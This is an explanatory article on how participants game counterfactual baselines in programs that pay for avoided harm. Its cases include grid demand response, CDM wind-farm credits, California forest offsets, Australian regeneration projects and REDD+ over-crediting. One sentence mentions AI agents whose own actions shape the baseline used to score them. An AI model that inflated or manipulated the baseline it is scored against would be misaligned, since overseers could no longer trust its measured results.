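# Gaming of counterfactual baselines in programs that pay for avoided harm

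## What does it mean to pay for harm that did not happen?

Some programs pay people for harm that did not happen. Grid operators pay customers to use less power when supply runs short, an arrangement called demand response. Carbon markets pay landowners to leave forests standing and chemical plants to destroy waste gases they might otherwise vent. The payment depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the program. Nobody can observe what would have happened to check the estimate, and the people being paid can often choose the baseline or raise it. Gaming a baseline means using that freedom to get paid for preventing more harm than was actually prevented.

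Take a factory that would ordinarily use 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity between four and five o'clock on a hot afternoon. The grid operator, short of power, offers a dollar for every kilowatt-hour the factory does without. The factory stops one production line, its meter records 160, and the operator pays $40. The rule behind the payment is

payment = price × (baseline − measured outcome)

or, in this case, $1 × (200 − 160). Carbon programs use the same rule with tonnes in place of kilowatt-hours. Millard-Ball (2012), in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, a study of schemes that would reward developing countries for cutting emissions across a whole sector such as transport, writes it as p × (b − z): the price of an offset times the gap between the baseline and the country's actual emissions. The unit of sale there is the carbon credit, or offset, which Delacote, L'Horty and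 colleagues (2026), in *Improving Carbon Credit Markets*, define as a tradable certificate for one metric ton of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, avoided or removed.

Real factories can earn much more than $40. Nucor's steel mill in Sedalia, Missouri, stood to receive about $1.14 million a year for cutting its power use by roughly 19,000 kilowatts on request, at $60 per kilowatt per year. The figures come from *Staff's Suggestions in Opposition to Non-Unanimous Stipulation and Agreement*, a May 2026 filing in which the Missouri Public Service Commission Staff asked the state's utility regulator to reject the arrangement.

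### Why anyone pays this way

Prevention can cost less than coping with the harm. A utility has to secure enough generating capacity for the hours of highest demand, and it may be cheaper to pay a mill to switch off for a few of those hours than to buy the capacity. Evergy, the utility that serves Nucor, claimed that the mill's cuts in 2021 and 2022 avoided more than $2.5 million in capacity costs for $1,137,780 in incentives. The commission's staff objected that Evergy had produced no workpapers to support the $2.5 million figure. *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (Bushnell 2010) gives a carbon example. If cutting one more ton costs 20 euros inside the European emissions trading system and 2 euros through preventing deforestation in Africa, a European firm that finances the African project instead saves 18 euros, and total emissions stay the same.

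A tax or a cap would reach the same cheap reductions as a subsidy, so their low cost does not explain why the payer offers a subsidy. A cap would also spare the regulator from guessing at a baseline. Bushnell observes that the baseline under a cap is essentially zero, because a firm must hold an allowance for every ton it emits. Payers turn to subsidies mostly where they cannot tax or forbid the harm. Bushnell's reasons are that emissions cross the borders that limit regulators' powers, that some sources, such as land use, are too scattered to monitor under a cap, and that some industries persuade their governments to exempt them. Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik (2026), in *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets*, add the limited administrative capacity of many developing countries and the repeated failure to establish a carbon price in the United States. A grid operator is in a similar position,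 because disconnecting customers by force would cause the kind of blackout it is trying to prevent.

### The number that no meter records

In the factory example, a meter measures the 160, but someone has to estimate the 200 because no instrument can measure it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees American wholesale power markets. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) quotes the US rule that defines demand response as a reduction by customers from their "expected consumption". *Demand Response Baseline Methodologies* (2024), a manual from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives the industry-standard definition of the baseline as an estimate of the electricity a customer would have consumed if the operator had not called for a cut.

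The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program. The baseline is the number the program uses in place of the counterfactual to calculate a payment. In the example both are 200, but nobody at the grid operator could know that they match.

In *Measurement and Verification for Demand Response*, guidance written for a US federal project, Goldberg and Agnew (2013) say the basic difference between paying a power station and paying a customer to use less electricity is that an operator can meter generation but not a reduction. They also show how a modest error in the baseline can cause a much larger percentage error in the payment. For a load of 200 kilowatts, a baseline that is off by 20 kilowatts is wrong by 10 percent. If the customer cut its load by 40 kilowatts, the same error makes the calculated reduction, and so the payment, wrong by 50 percent.

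Even a good forecasting model cannot settle how much electricity customers would have used without the program. Forecasters can check an ordinary forecast of tomorrow's demand against tomorrow's meter reading and use the error to improve the model. They cannot do this with a baseline, which estimates what demand would have been if the program had not called for a cut. The review *Baseline Load Estimation Using Intelligent Performance Quantification for Incentive-Based Demand Response Programs* (2026) notes that observed data can neither measure nor validate a baseline directly. Testing a method on days when nobody called for a cut helps, but it does not show that the method was right on the day of a cut.

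The Nucor dispute was about whether the mill's baseline was reliable. Evergy took the mill's last ten ordinary weekdays, dropped the lowest, and averaged the other nine hour by hour. The commission's staff replied that the mill's load varies too widely for an average to mean much, and that an uncertain baseline makes the reduction, the payment and the benefit to other customers uncertain too. Evergy answered that nobody had produced direct evidence of overstated reductions. The staff offered none, but argued that Evergy had to prove the baseline right. The regulator approved the mill's participation, with conditions, on August 5, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Evergy-Nucor Agreement with Conditions* (2026). ERCOT may bar a load this erratic from a program or, in its emergency service, require the customer to drop to a fixed level, which avoids having to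 estimate what the customer would otherwise have used.

Two more terms follow from the gap between baseline and counterfactual. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. A project that is profitable without the payment, required by law, or ordinary practice in its industry will usually fail this test, as Broekhoff and colleagues explain. Over-crediting means paying for more avoided harm than actually occurred, whatever the cause. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and it shouldn't, because some causes are much more blameworthy than others.

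### How a payment comes to exceed the harm avoided

Suppose the operator sets the baseline at 220. As before, the factory would have used 200 without the program and uses 160 with it. The operator pays $60 for $40 worth of reduction. Gaming is hard to catch in large part because each of the histories below could leave the same entries in the operator's books (a baseline of 220, use of 160 and a payment of $60).

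The operator may have made an honest mistake and set the baseline 20 too high because the recent weekdays it averaged happened to be busy ones for the factory. In that case, the factory did not cause the error and may not know about it. Mistakes can also work against the seller. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) describes wind-farm operators who respond to a higher offset price by getting more output from existing turbines, perhaps by cutting maintenance downtime. Conventional accounting treats these turbines as non-additional and leaves out the extra output, so it can credit less than the real reduction.

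Under adverse selection, the factory still doesn't manipulate its baseline, but it knows its own plans better than the operator does. It enrols because it can see that a baseline of 220 is generous, while a neighbour whose baseline of 180 is too low stays away. In the extreme case, the factory had already planned to stop the production line that afternoon. Its counterfactual was then 160, and the whole $60 pays for a reduction that would have happened anyway.

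A participant has more leverage if the program lets it choose the forecast. Suppose the rules accept two methods, one of which gives 180 and the other 220, and the factory picks. Both methods may be reasonable. ERCOT's manual lists seven types of baseline, but the operator judges which of them suit a given load. Carbon programs have often been less strict. Delacote and colleagues report that many let project developers propose the methodology, and the results tend to favor the developers.

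Lastly, the participant can change real conditions to raise the baseline, either by inflating it or by postponing improvements that would lower it. In baseline inflation, the factory makes its use look higher than normal while the operator is measuring. It might run idle machines on the weekdays that go into the average, raising the average from 200 to 220. It might also buy more power than usual, as the Rumford paper mill in Maine did in 2007 when it turned down its own generator during the measuring period. In postponement, a factory that was about to replace an old motor, which would have cut its use from 220 to 200, delays the purchase to keep the higher figure.

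In harm creation, the participant produces more of the harm in order to be paid for removing it. For example, the factory could buy a 20-kilowatt heater it doesn't need, run it every afternoon, and switch it off whenever the operator calls. An inspector could see a real reduction, because the factory would have used 220 kilowatts without that day's call, but without the program it would have had no heater and used 200. Baseline inflation can stop as soon as the operator has calculated the baseline, whereas harm creation has to continue for as long as the payments do, because the participant is paid for removing the extra harm. Researchers have made this charge against refrigerant factories that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas.

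Bushnell sorts much of this into two standard economic categories: adverse selection, and moral hazard for firms that act to inflate their baselines. A finer ordering is more useful for working out what a remedy would have to do. It ranks cases by how much control the participant has over the counterfactual and the number used to estimate it. The participant controls nothing in honest error, only whether to join in adverse selection, and the number itself in forecast choice. When it changes the world, it controls the facts from which the number is calculated. The questions that follow keep to this order, from carbon offsets and forest projects to electricity customers and waste-gas factories, and later to AI agents whose own actions shape the baseline used to score them.

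False attribution can occur even when the baseline is exactly right. Many small customers enrol through an aggregator, a firm that bundles their reductions and takes a share of the payment. An aggregator could report a cut made by a bakery that never signed up, or invent readings for a cut that nobody made. Carbon markets have similar problems, which Broekhoff and colleagues group as double counting: two credits issued for the same ton, two buyers using the same credit, or a credit sold for a reduction that another party also claims, as when an energy-saving project sells credits while the local power plant counts the same reduction toward its regulatory target. Preventing these failures requires registries, identity checks and audits rather than better forecasting.

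### Why only random error cancels

Suppose a hundred such factories join the program, and each uses 160 kilowatt-hours instead of the 200 it would have used. The operator's estimates are noisy but right on average, so half the factories have a baseline of 220 and half have 180. The operator pays fifty factories $60 each and the other fifty $20 each, when each should have received $40. The total is still correct, at $4,000 for 4,000 kilowatt-hours saved.

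This depends on every factory taking part. Suppose stopping a production line costs a factory $30. A factory with a baseline of 180 would earn $20 and lose $10 overall, so it stays out. A factory with a baseline of 220 earns $60 and enrols. The operator now pays $3,000 for 2,000 kilowatt-hours. Its errors still average zero across all hundred factories, but they average 20 among the fifty it pays. The working paper *Bigger is Better* makes the same point about deforestation, where any regulator will make errors in predicting baselines and participants will sort themselves accordingly. If the operator raises each baseline by 10, the payment just covers costs for the half with the lower baselines and every factory enrols, but the operator pays $5,000 for 4,000 kilowatt-hours. Lowering each baseline by 20 would make payments match the real savings of the factories that enrol, but half would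 stay out. Millard-Ball finds the same tradeoff between participation and spurious credits in transport, and in most of the scenarios he simulated, more than three-quarters of the offsets were non-additional.

For baseline errors to cancel out, participants must also lose as much from baselines set too low as they gain from baselines set too high. Many schemes have a "no-lose" rule, under which a participant that ends up above its baseline owes nothing. If all hundred factories enrol and none cuts, the fifty with high baselines collect $20 each and the other fifty pay no penalty, so the operator spends $1,000 and gets no reduction. Goldberg and Agnew warn of a milder version in demand response, where equal and opposite errors may settle at different market prices.

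Errors also don't cancel if they are all in the same direction. If a slow week in the industry lowers every factory's counterfactual to 180 while the baselines stay at 200, the operator overpays everyone. Bushnell points out that this is less alarming than it looks, at least for the harm itself, because factories outside the program are also using less than expected, so total use may be lower than the operator planned for.

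Letting participants choose their forecasting method can bias baselines upward even when each method is unbiased. Suppose two methods each give 180 or 220 with equal probability, independently of each other. Each is right on average, at 200. But a factory that can choose the higher result gets 220 three times out of four, so its baseline averages 210. The bias does not average out across more factories, because each of them picks the higher figure. The same is true of idle machines and unwanted heaters, since no participant spends money to lower its own baseline.

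## Why are carbon offsets often paid for reductions that would have happened anyway?

A carbon program can measure a wind farm's output correctly and still pay for no additional reduction in emissions, if the developer would have built the farm anyway. Programs therefore ask developers to show in advance that a project needs the money. Most of the evidence is a forecast that the developer supplies, and the developer usually pays the auditor who checks it.

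### How a project proves that it needs the money

The largest offset program has been the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which grew out of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It let industrialized countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. Under this and similar programs, project developers use some mix of three tests to argue that their cuts would not have happened without the payments.

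The investment test compares a project's forecast rate of return with the minimum that investors would accept. If that minimum is 12 percent, a wind farm passes when it would return 10 percent without credits and 13 percent with them, because the credits appear to determine whether it gets built. In a barrier test, the developer argues that some other obstacle would stop the project, such as banks that won't lend for an unfamiliar technology, and that credits would help overcome it. The common-practice test checks whether similar plants already operate in the region without credits. If many do, a claim to need credits is hard to believe, though a developer can make its plant look unusual by defining "similar" or "region" narrowly.

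*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CDM checked these claims. The developer made its case in a design document, which went to the host country's government, then to an accredited auditor, and finally to the CDM's Executive Board. Many documents relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculations. Even when a developer supplied detailed figures, the authorities had no way to verify the forecast returns.

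Developers typically pay both the auditors and the certifiers, the bodies that approve projects and issue credits, according to SOMO's *The carbon offset industry on trial* (2026), an opinion piece from a Dutch research group. An auditor who rejects too many projects can expect developers to hire someone else. Certifiers have a similar conflict of interest. Climate policy experts quoted on the blog reddmonitor point out that certifiers earn revenue from registering projects and issuing credits, and compete for market share. The Ecologist's *Carbon credits 'a free pass for polluters'* describes research by Thales West, which found that some auditors relied on what project staff told them instead of checking independently.

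West, quoted in The Canary, proposes that developers pay the certifier and that the certifier assign an auditor at random. The auditor would then have less reason to please the developer, but the certifier would still earn more by issuing more credits.

### Ten wind farms

Suppose developers are considering ten wind farms. Credits sell for $10 each, and an application costs $1 million in consultants' and auditors' fees. Four of the sites are windy, three are moderate and three are poor. A windier farm generates more electricity, so it makes more money and earns more credits. The figures below are for each farm over its lifetime.

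| Site | Farms | Profit without credits | Credit revenue | Gain from applying at $1m | Gain from applying at $2.5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | 4 | $5m | $4m | $3m | $1.5m |
| Moderate | 3 | −$1m | $3m | $1m | −$0.5m |
| Poor | 3 | −$4m | $2m | −$3m | −$4.5m |

The windy farms gain most from applying because all their credit revenue, after the fee, is extra profit. A moderate farm spends a third of its credit revenue covering its losses, and a poor one loses money even with credits. So seven farms apply. If the program approves them all, they receive 2.5 million credits, and 1.6 million of those (64 percent) go to the four farms that developers would have built anyway.

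The investment test is supposed to reject those four. But suppose each expects to sell $50 million of electricity and spend $45 million. If the developer assumes electricity prices 11 percent lower, the $5 million profit becomes a loss of $500,000. Adding $4 million of credits makes the farm profitable again, so it passes the test. An auditor would struggle to call the forecast false, since a cautious developer might have made the same one in good faith.

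The regulator could respond by demanding more documents. If that raises the cost of an application to $2.5 million, the windy farms still gain $1.5 million each, while the moderate farms would lose $500,000 each and drop out. The stricter paperwork would then exclude every additional project and keep all the others. A requirement helps only if it is harder for a profitable farm to meet than for an unprofitable one, and extra paperwork is equally hard for both.

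A wind farm could realistically sell $4 million of credits alongside $50 million of electricity. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) notes that credit revenue is often low compared with electricity sales, and that credit prices fluctuate. A bank deciding whether to finance a wind farm is therefore unlikely to give credit income much weight.

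### The wind farms next door

Researchers can avoid relying on a developer's forecast by looking at what other developers built without credits. If a worse wind farm was built nearby without them, the better one probably didn't need them either. Calel and colleagues used this test on 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for CDM credits. They classed a registered farm as "blatantly inframarginal", meaning that it would very likely have been built anyway, if an unregistered farm from the same state and year was smaller, less windy and farther from the grid.

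In 2011, for example, the CDM supported a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits. The smaller farm was expected to produce about 5 percent less power per megawatt and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Of the 476 registered farms, 257 met the definition, and they accounted for 52 percent of the credits. In principle this is a minimum, because the method misses any non-additional farm that has no worse neighbour to compare it with. The researchers also simulated awarding the same number of approvals by lottery. In 996 of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to blatantly inframarginal farms than the CDM had. They had deliberately picked a sector where the CDM should do well, according to earlier evaluations.

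The finding depends heavily on the assumption that bigger farms are more profitable. When the researchers compared only farms of nearly equal capacity, the share of registered farms that met the definition fell from 54 percent to 10 percent. Some of that drop occurred because closer matching leaves fewer farms to compare. There is also good evidence for the assumption, because planning costs are largely fixed and so are a smaller share of a large project's budget. Still, one developer's success in financing 7.5 megawatts doesn't prove that another could have financed twelve times as much. When the researchers allowed for this by treating each large farm as only partly non-additional, their estimate of wasted credits fell from 27 million to about 8 million, and the CDM did better than most of the lotteries. The evidence for substantial waste is strong, but the 52 percent figure is less certain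 than a minimum should be.

Institutions may matter more than adverse selection. Calel and colleagues list high application costs, manipulated documents and auditors' failures as possible explanations, but give more weight to the institutions that approved projects. Indian authorities wanted the projects that would contribute most to development, which were often large wind farms on good sites, and the Executive Board had limited capacity to vet and reject what national governments sent it. Officials, as well as owners, may therefore have pushed the profitable farms forward.

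### Other kinds of project

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories, and 16 percent for destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas. It was 25 percent for avoided deforestation and 11 percent for efficient cookstoves. For Chinese wind farms and changes in how American forests were managed, the researchers found no statistically significant reduction and counted the share as zero.

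Many of the other 84 percent of reductions never happened, so that figure does not show how many would have happened anyway. The main cookstove study found that developers had overstated how much people used the new stoves and how much fuel the stoves saved, but it did not test additionality. In a randomized trial of one Indian project, 40 percent of the households that received an efficient stove kept using their old one as well. US prosecutors have also brought fraud charges in the cookstove sector.

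The estimate of zero for wind power is uncertain for a different reason. It comes from a single study, by Chan and Huenteler, who found no significant evidence that Chinese wind farms with CDM funding were less financially viable than those without it. Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there was none. The Indian study could not resolve this uncertainty, because it identifies only the most obvious cases and gives no central estimate for the rest.

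More recent reviews have reached similar conclusions about offsets in general. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* concludes that many projects to avoid emissions lack additionality, while projects that remove carbon through forests and soils tend to overestimate how much they store. According to e-mc2.gr's *Carbon offsets fail to cut global heating due to ‘intractable’ systemic problems*, Stephen Lezak of Oxford University, who co-wrote a review of 25 years of evidence, said almost everything up to now had failed.

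### California's forests and the regional average

A program can set a standard baseline instead of relying on the developer's forecast. California's climate regulator, the Air Resources Board, did this for forests. It issues credits to American landowners who store more carbon than a baseline, which is often the average amount per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Landowners don't submit a rate of return that they could distort, but they can choose which land to enrol.

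Suppose a region contains equal areas of damp coastal forest, which holds 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and dry inland forest, which holds 50. The baseline is the region's true average of 100. A coastal owner who never intended to log can enrol and claim 50 tonnes per hectare on the first day without changing anything. An inland owner would have to double the carbon on the land to reach the baseline, so stays out. There is more to gain from choosing the right site when the average covers more varied forests.

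Probst and colleagues report that Badgley and colleagues examined 72 projects in California's program, found systematic over-crediting, and attributed it to adverse selection. Two other studies in the synthesis tested whether enrolment changed how owners managed their forests. Stapp and colleagues compared 90 projects across the United States with similar land outside the program and found no significant effect on average over the first five years. The enrolled land had been logged less for decades than the land used to set the baseline, so it had built up its extra carbon before anyone applied for credits. Coffield and colleagues found no sign of additional carbon in 16 projects in California.

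In Stapp's study, timberland investment managers and real estate trusts harvested less after enrolling, while other owners harvested more. The average obscures these changes. Some of these projects may therefore have been additional, but the program could not tell which ones from the baseline.

### Australia's invisible forests

Australia has an ongoing dispute about whether the trees in some carbon offset projects are growing at all, and whether they would have grown anyway. Under a method called human-induced regeneration, landholders earn credits for letting native forest return without planting trees, mainly by keeping livestock and feral animals off the land. Most of the projects are on outback rangeland that farmers never cleared. The projects have received more than 60 million credits, worth A$1.5 billion to A$2 billion, according to *Phantom forests and a carbon price that isn’t*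 (2026), an opinion piece in The Point, an outlet run by the Australia Institute, a think tank.

Researchers at the Australian National University and elsewhere studied 182 of these projects and found a negligible effect on woody vegetation (ANU, *Forest regeneration projects failing to offset carbon emissions*, 2024). Government and industry replied that the national satellite maps behind such studies were too coarse to detect young, scattered trees. The critics then obtained sharper imagery and released a new study, *Phantom Forests and the Safeguard Mechanism*, through the Australian Conservation Foundation in November 2026. The foundation is an environmental group, and its announcement, *‘Invisible forests’*, calls for a ban on coal and gas companies using offsets to comply with climate law.

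The study covered 50 projects. Forest cover had risen by six percentage points in the credited areas and by about half as much on neighbouring land. In 2025, 37 percent of the credited area was forested, although the credits issued implied 100 percent. Five researchers each inspected 3,000 squares of imagery and in 84 percent of cases saw no change, a decline or only a slight improvement.

Dean Smeulders, spokesman for the Clean Energy Regulator, which runs the scheme, told a Senate inquiry in October that "if the trees don't grow, the credits are not issued", according to The Queenslander's *‘Forests on the moon’* (2026). Andrew Macintosh, an ANU researcher and critic of the scheme, told the same hearing that some projects had earned credits on land that could never meet the growth targets.

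The fullest defence is a series of independent reviews of the regulator's checks. Brack (2026), in *Gateway Regeneration Checks for Human Induced Regeneration projects*, brought the total reviewed to 95 projects, with canopy measurements by independent foresters and ecologists on several hundred strips of land. Brack concluded that forest cover was increasing and that the national maps seriously understated it where trees were sparse. Areas that one national dataset classed as non-woody, with a nominal cover of 2.5 percent, actually averaged 12 to 14 percent. Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues make the same argument about the maps in *National-scale datasets underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian human-induced native forest regeneration*.

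That is a good answer to the older studies but a weaker one to the new study, which doesn't rely on those maps. Brack's sample also included only projects that had already passed the regulator's checks, and the field data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. But the 37 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because under the scheme's rules a ten-year-old project can pass with 10 percent canopy cover in each ten-hectare cell, and doesn't have to reach 20 percent across nearly all of its area until it is 15 to 20 years old.

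Better canopy measurements would not settle whether the trees needed the project to grow. Brack checked whether they were growing, which leaves additionality untested. Growth on neighbouring land provides a rough estimate of the counterfactual, and subtracting it reduces the 50 projects' gain from six percentage points to about three. An appendix to Brack's review lists healthy vegetation in the surrounding region as a reason for confidence that a project can reach forest cover. But that vegetation is also evidence against additionality, because it suggests that the trees would have come back without any payment.

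### When a payer can afford some waste

Defenders of credits can fairly reply that some projects do need them. Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the synthesis that found so little real abatement, argued in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) that credits can be an important investment in projects that are hard to finance otherwise. A stricter test would also reject some projects that need credits. If a developer's honest forecast for one of the moderate wind farms is slightly too high, the farm will look profitable without credits and fail the test. A payer who wants those farms built may have to fund some windy ones that would have been built anyway.

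This can be a sensible bargain for a government that is simply buying reductions. Suppose it pays $25 million for the 2.5 million credits in the wind example. Only the moderate farms' 900,000 credits represent real reductions, so each tonne actually avoided costs about $28. Calel and colleagues use an American government estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage. At that value the program is worth having, even though 64 percent of the credits are wasted. The money spent on the wasted credits goes to the owners of the windy farms, so it isn't destroyed.

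Now suppose that factories under an emissions cap buy the same credits, and each credit lets them emit one more tonne. They emit an extra 2.5 million tonnes while the moderate farms avoid 900,000, so the offset raises emissions by 1.6 million tonnes, whereas the subsidy lowered them by 900,000. An offset can normally do no better for the climate than break even, so there are no extra reductions to make up for credits given to farms that would have been built anyway. To make up for those credits, the additional farms would have to avoid about 2.8 tonnes for every credit they received. In Calel and colleagues' Indian data, the figure is 2.12 tonnes, which would mean that the remaining CDM farms had somehow brought about half of all the wind capacity built without credits.

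A regulator that knew the rate of waste could require factories to hand in 2.8 credits for each extra tonne, but each credit would then be worth about $3.60 to a buyer instead of $10. A windy farm would earn $1.44 million from its credits and still apply, while a moderate farm would earn $1.08 million, too little to cover both its losses and the $1 million fee. The discount would therefore drive out projects that need the income from credits to go ahead. PIK's *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining carbon markets* describes a similar effect in real markets, where cheap, low-quality credits push down the price until better projects are no longer viable.

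The European Union stopped accepting offsets in its emissions trading system in 2020, but about 40 percent of carbon pricing schemes still allow them. Australia's scheme lets large industrial sites use as many as they like, so a credit for trees that would have grown anyway can permit another tonne of emissions from a gas plant. Some buyers have begun to treat credits as contributions to climate work, without subtracting them from their own emissions. If such a credit pays for a reduction that would have happened anyway, the buyer has wasted its money, but the credit has not permitted any extra emissions.

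## Why did forest projects sell more avoided deforestation than they achieved?

REDD+ schemes pay for reductions in deforestation and forest degradation, mostly in tropical countries. A typical project pays for patrols, or helps nearby farmers earn a living without clearing more land, and sells credits for the forest it claims to have saved. REDD+ projects supplied about two-thirds of the non-agricultural land-use credits traded in 2021, according to Eos' *Carbon (Ac)Counting*.

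California gives landowners with the same type of forest in a region the same baseline. Verra, a Washington standards body that has certified more REDD+ projects than any other, let each developer forecast how much of its own forest would be cleared without the project. Researchers have since compared dozens of these forecasts with the clearing in similar forests that had no project. Most of the projects slowed clearing, but as a group they claimed to have prevented several times more of it than they did.

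### How a developer built a baseline

*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) describes the four Verra-approved methods behind most of these projects, VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015. A developer chose a method and then made decisions at almost every step.

1. Pick a reference region. A project area had to be fully forested at the start, so it had little clearing history of its own to extrapolate. The developer instead chose a wider area that was supposed to face the same pressures. Most of the methods required features such as slope and forest type to fall within 10 to 30 percent of the project's values. VM0009 set no such range.
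2. Measure past clearing in that region, usually over about ten years. The developer sorted the satellite images into forest and cleared land.
3. Forecast future clearing. The developer could continue the historical average or fit a trend. VM0007 also allowed a forecast based on population growth, and VM0015 accepted other simulation models.
4. Apply the forecast to the project forest. VM0006 and VM0009 gave the project a share in proportion to its size. VM0007 and VM0015 usually spread the region's expected clearing over a risk map, starting with the likeliest spots, and counted whatever fell inside the project. The developer chose the mapping algorithm and the factors that went into it, but was supposed to draw several maps and keep the most accurate.
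5. Subtract the clearing that actually took place. The developer measured this too, and deducted any clearing that the project had displaced onto other land.
6. Convert hectares into tonnes of carbon dioxide, using the developer's estimate of how much carbon the forest held.

In short,

credits = (forecast clearing − observed clearing − displaced clearing) × tonnes per hectare

An auditor checked the baseline, which then usually stayed fixed for ten years.

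A hypothetical project forest covers 100,000 hectares, holds 500 tonnes per hectare and loses 300 hectares a year with the project running. This example leaves out displaced clearing. The developer could defend using either of two reference regions. One is remote and has been losing 0.4 percent of its forest a year, while the other is near a road and has been losing 0.7 percent. The remote region looks more like the project forest does today, but the one near the road may show what will happen once settlers arrive.

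With the remote region, the baseline is 400 hectares a year, so the project counts as saving 100 hectares and earns 50,000 credits. With the roadside region, the baseline is 700 hectares and the project earns 200,000 credits, four times as many, although the baseline is less than twice as high. If clearing near the road has been speeding up, the developer could also fit a trend and forecast an average of 1 percent a year. The project would then earn 350,000 credits a year for the same trees.

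Real projects gave developers even more room to choose a baseline. West and colleagues built seven alternative baselines for each of four projects, using options that the four methods allow. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. The ratio was about 25 for a project in Peru and 24 for one in Brazil, but only five in the Democratic Republic of Congo and three in Colombia. For the Brazilian project, forecast clearing through 2018 ranged from 363 to 8,713 hectares, and much of the difference came from the algorithm used to map risk. The developer's official forecast was 4,547 hectares.

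The Congolese project's official reference region was about 650 kilometres from the forest it was supposed to represent, and was apparently more heavily populated and closer to major markets.

### Comparing projects with forests that had none

An evaluator working after the fact doesn't need to forecast clearing, because they can measure it in other forests over the same years. In a method called synthetic control, the evaluator finds a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose past clearing matches the project forest's. Clearing in that mix after the project begins is then used to estimate how much of the project forest would have been cleared without the project.

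In a hypothetical example, a forest lost 0.3 percent a year before its project started, while two unprotected forests lost 0.2 and 0.6 percent. Weighting the first unprotected forest three times as heavily as the second gives an average loss of 0.3 percent, so this weighted average can serve as the control. After the project starts, clearing falls to 0.1 and 0.4 percent in the two unprotected forests, which lowers the average to 0.175 percent. If the project forest now loses 0.1 percent, the project has prevented 0.075 percentage points of clearing. A baseline fixed at the old rate would have credited it with 0.2 points, including the 0.125-point decline that also happened in the unprotected forests.

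Real studies match each project to control forests with similar clearing in each year before the project began, and with similar features such as slope and distance to roads. Researchers can test a control by building it from the earlier pre-project years and checking whether it predicts clearing in the later pre-project years. They also run placebo tests, in which they treat forests without a project as if they had one, to see how large a gap between a forest and its control can arise by chance.

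*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) used synthetic control to check developers' baselines in Brazil. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study by a separate team. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022) instead paired small patches of forest inside a project with similar patches outside it. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations, including these four.

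| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2020 | 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon | Synthetic control | Clearing was consistently below the control in 4 projects, and by more than chance would explain in 1 |
| *A global evaluation*, 2022 | 40 projects in 9 countries | Matched patches | Clearing was 47% lower than in matched patches over five years |
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 27 projects in 6 countries | Synthetic control | 6 of 26 usable sites showed some reduction; 5.5 million of 89 million expected credits were real |
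| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 52 projects in 12 countries | Synthetic control | 19% met their reported emissions targets; 13.2% of tradable credits were real |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | 44 projects | Six evaluations combined | 36 projects reduced clearing; total claims were 10.7 times the independent estimates |

A 47 percent cut in clearing produced so few real credits because these forests were losing little to begin with. For example, cutting the annual rate of loss from 0.4 to 0.2 percent in a forest of 100,000 hectares halves the clearing but saves only 200 hectares a year. A developer who had set the baseline at 1 percent would claim to have saved 800.

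The studies disagree about individual projects. Verra pointed out in a 2023 review that two of them reached different results for the same 12 Brazilian projects. West's study found less deforestation than in the controls at 33 percent of the projects, while the matched-patch study found less at 92 percent. Tang and colleagues also found comparatively strong results in Brazil. The evidence that developers as a group claimed too much is therefore much stronger than the evidence about any one project.

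The size of the excess is uncertain too. The 10.7 figure compares total claims with total estimated savings, so the largest projects dominate it. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 26.5. The average ratio per project was 4.1. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine biggest issuers, claims by the rest were about four times too high. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had saved more than they claimed. The six evaluations are also not fully independent, because researchers who worked on the synthesis also worked on all of them except Tang's.

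### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to separate the causes. The median developer claim was that a project had saved 0.95 percent of its forest a year, whereas the median independent estimate was 0.18 percent. The researchers then put the developers' figures into their own calculation, one at a time, to see how much of the gap each one produced.

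The choice of reference region accounted for about 57 percent of the gap between the avoided deforestation that projects sold and what they achieved. Reference regions were easier to reach than the project forests and had already lost more trees. One Peruvian project used an adjacent region, but the average travel time there was 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours inside the project. Across the 17 projects, the reference regions lost forest about 1.7 times as fast as the matched controls during the same years.

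The forecasts accounted for about 78 percent of the gap. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because a difference in maps narrowed the gap. Developers' maps tended to show less clearing than the European Union satellite dataset that the researchers used, and this lowered the baselines. These shares are rough because, with only 17 projects, most of the separate effects were not statistically significant, including the faster clearing in reference regions.

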